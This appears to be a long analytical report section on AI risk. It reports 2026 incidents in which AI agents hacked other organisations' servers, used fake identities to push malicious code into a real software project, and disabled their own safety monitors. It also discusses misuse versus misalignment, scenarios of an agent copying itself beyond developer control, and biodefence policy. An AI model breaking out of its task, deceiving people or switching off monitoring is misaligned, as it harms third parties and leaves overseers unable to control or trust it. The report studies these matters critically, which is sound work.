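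The episode showed several advantages an AI might have over human attackers. Less than three days after the first message on the board, the agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. An agent whose budget was running low passed its notes to a successor, which then gave hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents risked or ended their own runs to obtain information for the group, and when one hesitated, another urged it to honour its commitment. The agents also made many mistakes. They overwrote one another's work and raised false alarms, and one accidentally impersonated another.

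Lee had predicted that some of a rogue AI's human recruits would tell the government, but none of the agents at OpenAI alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered it. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined the attack. Among the few that objected, one refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it regarded this as manipulating a real person. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and then carried on.

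This counts against Lee's argument that separate copies will limit one another's power. OpenAI had tried to keep these copies apart, but they cooperated when they discovered one another. Lee had also written that nobody would have a reason to let a science chatbot hack into someone else's data centre, but nobody gave these agents permission for their attack. In Lee's defence, the agents were taking a hacking test with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Nearly all of them were also copies of one model from one company, so we can't infer from the attack whether rival companies' systems would cooperate.

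The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, had a smaller incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' filters. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test.

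| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to insert malicious code into a real software project. The agent used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. The record of the five other models offers limited reassurance, because even if they misbehaved in 5 per cent of runs, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing no cases in 44 runs.

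A mistake in the instructions was partly responsible, since in some runs it led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond its limits to solve the challenge. In other runs, the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published separate follow-up studies. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), researchers replayed the worst run from chosen points and changed what the model knew. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) gives the results. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, but in only 13 per cent when its notes warned beforehand that it might harm real people. After starting the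 attack, it stopped of its own accord in 2 per cent of replays, and in only 5 per cent when researchers inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers.

A warning at the start was far more effective than one in the middle, because by then the model had taken its own progress notes as proof that its approach was sound. Anthropic calls this "momentum". A human plot can gain momentum too, as Aum's first murders made the later ones easier, but that happened over years.

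In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports that three other models began the attack in 0 to 13 per cent of similar replays. It is unclear how reassuring this is. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

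More cases followed, and by October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected their systems, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. That month, OpenAI also disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during ordinary coding work, and said it had no "satisfying explanation" (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026).

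The evidence for the newest case is thinner. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian blog post based on a BleepingComputer report of 16 November, describes an experiment in which the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to stop. On 20 October, about 40 of them began probing the live website of Epoch AI for confidential information. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents returned to the real one. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

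### What the incidents reveal about motive

Researchers can infer a model's motives only from what it does and writes, and neither is a perfect guide. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol sort the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. It judged that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or passwords, and 21 wanted to help other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators did not have time to check its work carefully.

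None of these reasons involves a wish to kill or rule people. In September, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about four earlier incidents in which its models broke into outside systems. It blamed recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model explains away evidence that its target is real. It found no sign that the models had coordinated, pursued goals beyond their task or tried to evade oversight. Anthropic also says Mythos 5 had no goals of its own in AISI's test.

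Anthropic is judging its own products here, and it has already corrected itself once. In July it said the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently. According to The Decoder, METR also wants all AI companies to look into the "motives" behind such behaviour and how training produced them.

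The 66 agents with a broader interest in infrastructure and passwords may matter most for the question of takeover. The usual argument for expecting AI to seek power is that resources are useful for almost any goal. These agents sought unauthorized access for the sake of a test score, which supports one part of that argument but does not show that an agent would want to keep its access after the test.

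Unlike the agents in the 2026 incidents, the patient AIs in Karnofsky's essay would avoid noisy attacks on strangers' servers that were likely to get them caught. The incidents are therefore much better evidence of recklessness than of a hidden plan. They reveal little about whether any system has such a plan, since one that did would have good reason to behave well in tests. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

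Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that some critics blame the companies' poor security. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity at Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last one we get. Both may be right, because poor security explains how the agents reached other people's systems but not why they attacked them.

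The agents damaged only software and data because those were all they could reach. If a factory accepted designs over the internet, an equally reckless agent might misuse it to complete some unrelated task, and people could die even though neither the agent nor its user wanted to hurt anyone. Nobody knows how likely that is. The 90 per cent of agents that joined a hacking attack are not comparable to Bostrom's one person in a million who would kill on a mass scale. Breaking into a server is far less serious than killing, and some of the same agents refused to send an unwanted email.

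## Whether misuse and misalignment are separate risks

An agent that kills people while recklessly finishing an ordinary task is hard to place in the sceptics' comparison. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, describes how disasters are usually sorted by who wanted them, into misuse, misalignment and accidents, meaning outcomes that nobody in power wanted. She doubts that these categories help much with real scenarios. For example, an AI might give a group of people what they want at the expense of distant or future resources that they neither own nor care about.

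Researchers disagree about where accidents belong. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a scheme that groups accidents with misuse and separates both from misaligned AI. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) mentions a common scheme that counts misalignment as a kind of accident. Moving accidents from one category to the other could reverse the ranking of the two risks. In this report, the reckless agent counts as misaligned because neither its developer nor its user intended what it was trying to do.

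### One order, four outcomes

Suppose an extremist tells a capable agent to black out a city for a week, expecting a few hundred people to die.

If the agent does only what the extremist orders, this is misuse, because the extremist intended the harm. If its developer trained it to refuse such orders, the agent is aligned with its user but not with its developer, so calling an AI "aligned" means little unless we specify with whom.

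If the agent refuses, neither risk has materialised. The extremist can still try another model, or train an open-weight one not to refuse.

The agent might also exceed its instructions and disable the whole country's grid to stop engineers from restoring the power, killing 100,000 people. This would be both misuse and misalignment, because the extremist ordered an attack but neither he nor the developer wanted one on that scale. The agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 also went beyond their tasks, though with far less serious results.

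Finally, the agent might pursue its own goals. In that case, it accepts the order because the extremist has money, accounts and helpers, which it uses to copy itself onto computers that its developer doesn't control. The blackout may never happen. This is misalignment, and the extremist is working for the agent while he thinks he is using it. Such a man could be useful to an AI that needs people to do physical work for it, because he already breaks the law and hides from the police.

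Some orders are harder to classify as misuse or misalignment. In the comments on the online post *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, one person imagined someone telling every new model to become superintelligent and then destroy humanity. If a model obeyed, that would be misuse by definition, but from then on it would look exactly like an AI takeover. Another replied that this would become possible only shortly before AI was dangerous without such an order, so preventing it would delay the danger only briefly.

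### Ngo's case for dropping the distinction

Richard Ngo, who worked on these questions at OpenAI, thinks most misuse will come to resemble misalignment. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, he argues that people use today's AI as a tool, but that misusing an agent will mostly mean telling it to act on its own. After that first instruction, he expects the results to look much the same as misalignment.

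Ngo also thinks that much of the technical work on the two risks is the same. Developers monitor users to catch misuse and AI systems to catch misalignment, and can use much of the same equipment for both. Researchers have to find the rare inputs that make a model act completely differently, whether because someone planted a backdoor (a hidden trigger) or because the model is deceptive and behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave. A jailbreak, which is a message that gets a model to do something it should refuse, could come from a person or another AI.

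Ngo argues that, for governments, the size of the actor often matters more than whether a human or an AI is in charge. Publishing a powerful model looks dangerous if terrorists are the main biological threat, but it might help if states are, because states will have such models anyway and defenders would gain access too. A misaligned AI on a single server in the Bahamas is also a very different problem from one that runs throughout a major army. Ngo would therefore replace the categories of misuse and misalignment with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to seize power illegitimately.

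*AI-enabled coups* supports him on this point. Its scenarios, in which a small group uses AI to take over a country, apply almost unchanged to AI takeover. Many of the precautions do too, such as checking models for secret loyalties and stopping insiders from tampering with training.

Ngo's scheme groups the threats differently from the sceptics' ranking. Terrorists with a good agent and a rogue AI on a rented server would both be small coalitions, while an AI that ran an army would belong with the states. The scheme also has a gap. Ngo lists terrorist groups among his coalitions, but the terrorists who matter most to the dilemma, such as Sumner's imagined successor to the Unabomber, want to kill people rather than gain power.

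I think Ngo is mostly right about stopping an attack that has already begun, but mostly wrong about forecasting how many there will be. He sets aside the first step, which is what a forecaster most needs to know. The number of misuse attempts depends on how many people want to kill and can get a capable agent, while the number of misaligned agents depends on how developers train them.

### Why others keep it

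The roboticist Anca Dragan distinguishes between misuse, accidents, misalignment and wider systemic risks. In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, she says that very smart people talk past one another on this subject, and that it helps to be clear about the technical path by which an AI might cause harm.

Others point to differences in the remedies. *Alignment is not all you need* suggests that society can deal with most misuse by building on existing efforts, such as those against bioterrorists, and by making critical infrastructure more resilient. Misalignment is much harder to deal with, since researchers have worked on it for years without finding a solution. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that policymakers are starting to address misuse but know less about misalignment. If so, a government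 that used a single label for both risks could believe it was working on both when it was working only on misuse.

The remedies for misuse and misalignment partly overlap. *Risk Areas* summarises a technical safety strategy that treats the two risks separately. To prevent misuse, it relies on security, restricted access, monitoring and safeguards in the model. For misalignment, the companion page *Addressing Misalignment* describes training a model with the right goals and then guarding against the possibility that the training failed, again partly through monitoring and access controls. The work of giving a model the right goals remains separate from the work of deciding who may use it.

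The online post about the "high-order bit" overlooks this difference. It argues that harmful orders will become a problem long before misaligned superintelligence does, and that an AI that refused harmful orders even from a cunning adversary would almost certainly not cause unintended harm either. A commenter objected that this treats two tasks as one. Developers would have to build an AI that does no harm whoever is in charge, and somebody would also have to keep bad people from commanding it. An AI that refuses an extremist's orders could still pursue its own ends later.

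### Nielsen's argument about power

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the debate puts too much weight on who is in control. He imagines a doomsday cultist asking a superintelligence to design and release a pandemic virus. An aligned system would refuse, but somebody has to decide which truths are too dangerous to reveal, and armies, open-source developers and people who value knowledge for its own sake would draw the line in different places. Safeguards are also easy to remove. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who needed only a few hundred dollars to make an open-weight model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.

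He sees a deeper reason why such safeguards won't last. Understanding reality is a clear goal, but people will always argue about which parts of it an AI should withhold, so unrestricted systems will be easier to build than aligned ones. We also can't have only the good discoveries. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but it also helped physicists build nuclear weapons.

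On this view, a rogue superintelligence is only one of the ways a vulnerable world might be destroyed. Nielsen thinks concentrating on it has led people into two mistakes. Some find a rogue superintelligence implausible and so dismiss every existential risk from AI, while those who fear one often work on alignment, which makes AI more useful and so brings dangerous capabilities sooner. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and ChatGPT's success helped start a race towards superintelligence.

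Many readers replied that nobody could use a superintelligence safely without alignment, and asked whether Nielsen wanted uncontrolled ones. He answered in a June 2025 postscript that he doesn't oppose alignment but regards it as a subsidiary goal. He thinks people have confused controlling a superintelligence with being safe from one. He compares them to a swimmer with weak arms who hopes to reach the Olympics and would benefit from stronger arms, but who will end up as a weightlifter if she cares about nothing else.

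He adds that safety depends on a system's surroundings as well as on the system itself. Safe matches alone can't prevent fires, for example. Fire cost the United States about $328 billion in 2014, including $273 billion for protection, much of it built into ordinary buildings. Similarly, a world with several aligned superintelligences could still be very dangerous, because their owners would want different things and might fight.

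Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and colleague of Nielsen's, raised a more difficult objection: if a single superintelligence will end up in charge of everything, its goals will determine the future, so alignment is the goal. Nielsen replies that even then alignment would be a subsidiary goal, and companies will pay for it anyway because it helps them sell their products. He concludes that people choosing what to work on should usually choose something else, such as better governance. He admits that the issue is complicated, because alignment work may have hastened superintelligence while also making it less likely that a single one will dominate.

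This answer depends on companies paying for the right kind of alignment. Customers notice when an assistant ignores their instructions, but they would not notice if a model was behaving well only until it had a chance to seize power. The market therefore rewards obedience more reliably than protection against such a model. Nielsen may also be right that alignment speeds up AI, but he relies heavily on the example of RLHF and doesn't estimate how much RLHF sped up progress.

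He doesn't side with the sceptics either. He says explicitly that he is not claiming that rogue superintelligence is unlikely or that misuse is the real worry. He also expects the first superintelligence to be extremely expensive and cheap ones to come later, which would give the makers of the first a head start over any terrorist.

Interfluidity's *Alignment is confinement* (2025) extends Nielsen's argument. If a superintelligence aligned with everyone's welfare discovered something that people could use to cause mass death, it might keep the discovery secret and even deceive scientists who were close to making it themselves. This would prevent misuse without any hostility towards humans, but the AI would be running the world and humans would be its pets. Whether this counts as a takeover depends on whether people would have agreed to it, and the AI might hide from them that there was a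 choice.

### The trade-off between the two risks

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that misuse and misalignment are both real dangers and ask whether reducing one increases the other. They consider a superintelligence powerful enough to dominate humanity if it tried.

A misaligned AI has a reason to seize power, because power would help it achieve almost any goal. That reason largely disappears if the AI's goals match those of its operators. But the AI will then pursue whatever its operators want, and they may want to dominate everyone else. They could not use a misaligned AI for this, because they could not rely on it to follow a long plan. An AI that reliably serves its user is therefore less likely to take over and more likely to be used as a weapon.

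Philosophers have challenged the first part of this argument. One objection is that extreme power may be hardly more useful than moderate power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that for an open-ended goal, such as maximising pleasure, more power nearly always helps. Another is that an AI might act on learned habits without having an overall goal. They answer that a highly capable AI would be able to plan, and that training selects habits because they work, so the habits could include seeking power. They grant that an AI with limited goals, or one that doesn't plan, might be less dangerous.

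They also deny that the trade-off holds by definition. An AI aligned with a small group can harm everybody outside it, but an AI aligned with every being whose interests matter morally would leave nobody outside. Alignment can also be static or dynamic. A statically aligned AI shares its operators' present goals and keeps those goals even if the operators change their minds. A dynamically aligned AI updates its goals as theirs change, which makes it less likely to turn against them but more useful to an operator who becomes a tyrant.

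An AI's reliability matters because serious plans have many steps. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and fails if the AI gets any of them wrong. If the AI does what the attacker wants 70 per cent of the time at each step, the attack succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent reliability it succeeds about 35 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, about 90 per cent of the time. Developers who make their agents more reliable for honest customers also make them more reliable for attackers, unless the agents recognise and refuse the attack.

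Partial alignment can leave both risks high. In the same example, if the AI were only 70 per cent reliable, a hundred independent attackers would still have about a 94 per cent chance that at least one would succeed. An AI that often departs from what its users want might also try to take over. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this the worst of both worlds. Both risks could also be low, because an AI might be aligned enough not to seize power and yet be a poor tool for a would-be dictator.

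They think present techniques are likely to lead to more misuse. Companies use RLHF, or a variant called constitutional AI in which a model does the rating, to make their systems helpful, honest and harmless. An attacker benefits from the helpfulness and honesty. The harmlessness hinders him, but he can get round it with jailbreaks or remove it with a little further training. The developers of constitutional AI acknowledged that it could make harmful systems easier to train. A third technique, representation engineering, changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity while it runs, and can make the model more or less honest. For now it mostly requires the access that a developer has, but anyone who steals or downloads a model's parameters gets that access too.

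A highly capable AI determined not to be misused might be very hard to misuse. However, many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct its goals after training. Anyone who gained control of a corrigible AI could change its goals so that it served terrorists. An AI that resisted changes to its goals would be harder to misuse in this way, but also harder to correct if its developer had got the goals wrong.

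Making the extremist's agent more obedient to its user would have a different effect in each of the four cases:

| What the agent does | Risk | Effect of more obedience to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys | Misuse | The blackout is more likely to succeed |
| Refuses | Neither | The agent may start to obey |
| Exceeds its instructions | Both | Less damage beyond what the extremist ordered |
| Pursues its own ends | Misalignment | Takeover becomes less likely, but the agent may carry out the blackout |

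The evidence for the trade-off is mostly argument. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine only a few techniques, call the matter speculative and do not measure how much any technique adds to misuse. They do not want researchers to give up on alignment, which may be worth pursuing even if the trade-off is unavoidable. They would like more work on methods that might reduce one risk without adding to the other, such as making a model's good behaviour harder to break. A developer could also make the agent obey the company instead of the user. That would help against the extremist, but it would give the people who run the company more power.

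### Terrorism is one kind of misuse

The people who run an AI company could misuse AI on a much larger scale than terrorists could. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024) treats terrorism as a small part of the subject. It divides misuse into war, totalitarian rule and "decay", in which AI makes civilisation permanently more fragile. Terrorists with cheap weapons come under decay, along with failing infrastructure and the spread of misinformation. The centre defines misuse broadly enough to include reckless decisions, so a war that began with a faulty automatic warning would count.

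The overview summarises a longer report by Samuel Martin. Martin (2024), in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, rates how plausible each category is and how severe it would be. Terrorists could play a part in all three:

| Kind of misuse | Plausibility | Severity | How terrorists could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | Moderate | High | An attack could set off a war between states |
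| Totalitarian rule | Low | Moderate to high | Fear of attacks could justify mass surveillance |
| Decay | High | Moderate to low | Cheap weapons could allow constant attacks |

Martin considers war the biggest threat overall, because wars have often turned new technology to destructive ends and can escalate in clear ways. He adds that one of his decay scenarios may be a comparable threat. In it, millions of people can get weapons of mass destruction, terrorists attack almost continuously, and it becomes harder and harder for civilisation to rebuild. This scenario is close to the fast case of the sceptics' dilemma. He says his ratings are first impressions, and he made them before the AI agents of 2026 existed.

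The claim that misuse is worse than misalignment is different from the claim that terrorists are worse than misaligned AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an existential catastrophe is 3 per cent from war, 2 per cent from a seizure of power, 1 per cent from terrorism and 4 per cent from AI takeover. Misuse would then be the larger risk, at roughly 6 per cent, but terrorism would be only a quarter as large as takeover. Someone could therefore argue convincingly that humans with AI are more dangerous than AI alone without supporting the sceptics' conclusion that terrorists are more dangerous than misaligned AI. *AI-enabled coups* suggests that we should perhaps fear a human dictator even more than an AI takeover, which would be a reason to worry about misuse that has nothing to do with terrorists.

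Martin also names two conditions under which misuse would be the main concern. AI must advance gradually enough that people using dangerous systems remain the most important actors for years. The systems must also be reasonably well aligned, or not autonomous enough for misalignment to matter much. A sceptic who ranks terrorists first therefore assumes that developers will have largely solved or avoided the alignment problem.

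One kind of misuse can also lead to another. In one of Martin's scenarios, Western countries form an alliance in 2035 to protect themselves from rogue AI and from people who misuse AI. As the threat of mass terror attacks grows, the members accept more and more surveillance, which they intend to be temporary. But it becomes permanent, and the alliance gradually becomes totalitarian.

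## Which defences stop terrorists and which stop a misaligned AI

Defences can keep an attacker from getting a capable model or the right materials, detect an attack in time to stop it, deter an attacker who expects to lose, or protect the victims. Alignment works earlier, since a well-aligned AI would not attack. Most of these defences work better against one danger than the other, and some make the other danger worse.

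### Restricting access to models and equipment

Companies that host models can block requests and ban users, but open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones within months. Restrictions on models therefore mostly give defenders time, which helps only if they use it, for instance to develop vaccines. Restrictions on equipment can last longer because people can't download equipment as they can a model. Cheap manufacturing would reduce that advantage, especially if machines could copy themselves.

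Governments can also restrict research. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the US National Institutes of Health, as saying that a policy issued in July treats some categories of research as too risky to pursue, such as dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities. Terrorists who can't invent a weapon need somebody else to invent it first, so such limits would hinder them more than they would hinder an AI that could do the research itself.

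Against a misaligned AI, the restrictions that matter are those on the AI itself, such as which networks, bank accounts and machines it can reach, because keeping the public away from a model does not protect its developer. Somebody has to check that the developer enforces these restrictions. The Frontier Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make leading AI companies admit independent evaluators to assess their models' safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*, OpenAI backed that provision in September 2026 and endorsed three other bills that it says will help keep AI from adding to biological threats. Evaluators inside a company could check a model for misalignment and for ways terrorists could misuse it before anyone outside used it.

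### Screening DNA orders

A digital design for a pathogen is harmless until someone makes the pathogen. Many laboratories order DNA from specialised suppliers, which can intervene. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that a supplier compares each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and then fills, delays or rejects the order.

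The American government first issued voluntary guidance on screening nucleic acid orders in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the White House published OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which encouraged suppliers to adopt verifiable screening. Scientists with federal life-science funding had to buy from suppliers that followed it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025 an executive order told agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement took 18 months, longer than open-weight models usually take to catch up with closed ones.

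The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which also works on biological dangers, describes the new rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The policy was issued on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. Recipients of federal life-science money may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. The rules also cover benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. New ones must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised, except during limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

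The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so it leaves out most of the people the sceptics worry about. 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, gives several experts' reactions. Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Esvelt found key terms vague and hoped that suppliers would end up screening all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules don't apply to benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA without ordering any.

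In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for a law that requires suppliers to screen orders for synthetic nucleic acids, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine two existing bills into a law that covers every supplier. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that companies that won't comply would then lose access to the world's largest market. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that this might spread screening abroad without a treaty. About 34 per cent of the world's suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk, which would like the United States and China to discuss screening in their talks on AI.

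Even when most suppliers screen their orders, a buyer who can keep trying different suppliers is likely to succeed. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set targets for 2030 for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent screen and 90 per cent of those catch a particular order, a buyer who picks a supplier at random has a 28 per cent chance of getting it through. If he can try five suppliers without consequences, his chance rises to about 81 per cent. If police arrest him the first time a supplier rejects him, it stays at 28 per cent. Reporting suspicious orders therefore matters as much as blocking them, and the new policy requires screening companies to report flagged orders directly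 to authorities such as the FBI. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are lax, since an attacker who knew could order directly from one of them.

A misaligned AI trying to obtain a pathogen would face the same checks as a terrorist. It might be better at passing them, because it could recruit someone who works in a laboratory or break into the screening software. It could also avoid the checks by choosing a plan that needs no DNA.

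Screening also has to keep up with AI. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in which some AI-redesigned proteins got past screening software in computer tests. Nobody showed that the designs would be dangerous, and the software's makers released fixes before the study appeared. As benchtop machines get cheaper, the software inside each machine will matter more than the supplier's staff.

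### Surveillance and policing

Police can stop plots that screening misses, but at present they often discover these plots by accident. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* describes America's record of intercepting biological material as "defined more by luck than by design". Border agents can seize a suspicious sample but have no standard procedure for identifying it, and unlicensed laboratories have operated until someone found them by chance.

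Peterson and colleagues think that preventing biological attacks through monitoring would take something close to a pervasive surveillance state, because the police would have to watch small groups that use ordinary equipment. They cite the illegal drug trade, which moves goods and money on a huge scale despite decades of policing. A secret weapons laboratory could use the same channels.

Searching for the few people who would carry out such attacks also produces many false alarms. Suppose 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people want to kill on the largest scale, and a surveillance system recognises 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag 7,920 would-be killers and about 8 million innocent people. Police would have to investigate roughly 1,000 people to find each real threat, and if an investigation failed, they might not stop an attack.

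Watching people would reveal a misaligned AI only through its human helpers or the property and equipment they bought for it. Monitoring AI systems is more direct and can also catch people who misuse them. There are far fewer large data centres to monitor than people, at least until cheap manufacturing lets anyone build one.

### Bostrom's remedies and their critics

Bostrom considers two ways to stabilise a vulnerable world. One is extremely effective preventive policing, which would stop individuals before they could act. In an extreme version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. The other is global governance strong enough to settle problems between states. He thinks some vulnerabilities need only one of these and others need both.

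Policing mainly defends against terrorists. But if even one country refused to police its laboratories, an attack prepared there could kill people everywhere, so stopping terrorists might also require global governance. Governance also matters for misaligned AI, because an enforceable agreement to slow down might end a race to build superintelligence, while more street policing would not.

In Overcoming Bias, Hanson quotes Bostrom's admission that his paper says "almost nothing about the potential downsides" of these remedies, on the grounds that they are already well known. Hanson objects that anyone looking for unfamiliar benefits of stronger government should look just as hard for unfamiliar dangers. He cites the legal saying that bad cases make bad law. An unlikely catastrophe that more government would prevent is hard to weigh against an unlikely one that it would cause, and he thinks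 governments handle extreme scenarios especially badly. He would rather improve the quality of governance first.

The danger is tyranny, because a government that can stop every terrorist can also suppress any protest. If it rules the whole world, nobody can flee from it or compete with it. Bostrom has to reply that devastation would be worse. The strength of that reply depends on how vulnerable the world is, and until we know, we might build a permanent police state to stop a weapon that nobody was going to invent.

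Centralised surveillance could protect us from terrorists but make an AI takeover much easier. Humans could not watch the recordings of 8 billion people, so AI would have to do most of the watching. If that AI were misaligned, it would know where everyone was and could hide its helpers from the police.

### Deterrence

Threats of punishment have little effect on people who are willing to die. An AI can't be imprisoned, but its developer can retrain it or shut it down, so a patient AI has reason to care about its chance of success. Suppose new defences cut every attacker's chance of success from 90 to 45 per cent. Terrorists who would try anyway would succeed half as often. An AI that acts only with at least an 80 per cent chance would hold off, although it may wait for a better opportunity. Threats would do little to restrain reckless AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, since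 some of them risked their own runs.

Punishment also requires knowing whom to punish. When anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, officials blamed contaminated meat. Hindustan Times recounts that investigators later mapped the victims' locations and found they formed a line downwind from a military plant. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* summarises a warning by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense that AI might design biological agents that existing methods can't trace, although AI could also improve those methods. If anyone could make such weapons, there would also be more suspects. A misaligned AI might even frame one country for an attack on another.

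### Clean air and vaccines

Physical protection works without anyone identifying the attacker. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps can remove or disable airborne germs, and vaccines make people harder to infect. Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

Suppose each infected person infects three others, and each round of infection takes a little under five days. Cases then double about every three days, and about two thirds of people would have to be immune to stop the disease from growing. If cleaner air halved the number of infections, each patient would infect 1.5 others, cases would double only about every eight days, and immunity in one third of people would be enough. Cleaner air also starts working before anyone knows there is an outbreak.

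Filters protect us equally well whether a cultist or an AI released the germ. But an AI could study the defences and pick an attack they don't stop, such as one on food or electricity. Terrorists with good AI advisers might do the same. Filters would also be of limited use against mirror bacteria if those could spread through soil and crops.

### The balance between attack and defence

Cheap manufacturing would lower the price of protective equipment as well as weapons. Suppose that protecting 5 million buildings costs $10,000 each, or $50 billion in total, and that an attack costs $1 million. If both prices fall by 99 per cent, protection costs $500 million and an attack costs $10,000. Defence still costs 50,000 times as much as an attack, but a rich country could easily protect every building, while far more people could afford to attack. The lower prices therefore favour defenders only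 if the protection works reliably, because more attackers could exploit any gap.

Attackers also choose the time and place. The 2001 anthrax letters infected 22 people and killed five, according to Hindustan Times, but 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics and decontaminating postal buildings cost more than $200 million. The defenders had to treat everyone who might have been exposed because they did not know who had been.

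Speed can favour either the attacker or the defender. Early in an outbreak, a disease spreads by doubling, as self-copying machines do. A threat that doubles every three days grows about 1,000-fold during a 30-day response, but only about 10-fold during a 10-day one. In the example above, cleaner air slowed the disease's doubling time to about eight days. At that rate it would grow about 13-fold in 30 days, so cleaner air would help almost as much as responding three times as fast.

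Faster manufacturing shortens only part of the response. Suppose defenders take 12 of the 30 days to notice the threat, six to decide what to do, seven to make the equipment and five to distribute it. Instant manufacturing would cut the response to 23 days, and the threat would still grow about 200-fold. Noticing the threat ten days earlier instead would limit growth to about 100-fold. If new technology also let the threat double every day, even a 10-day response would allow 1,000-fold growth, so defenders have to speed up as much as attackers do to keep the threat from growing more than before.

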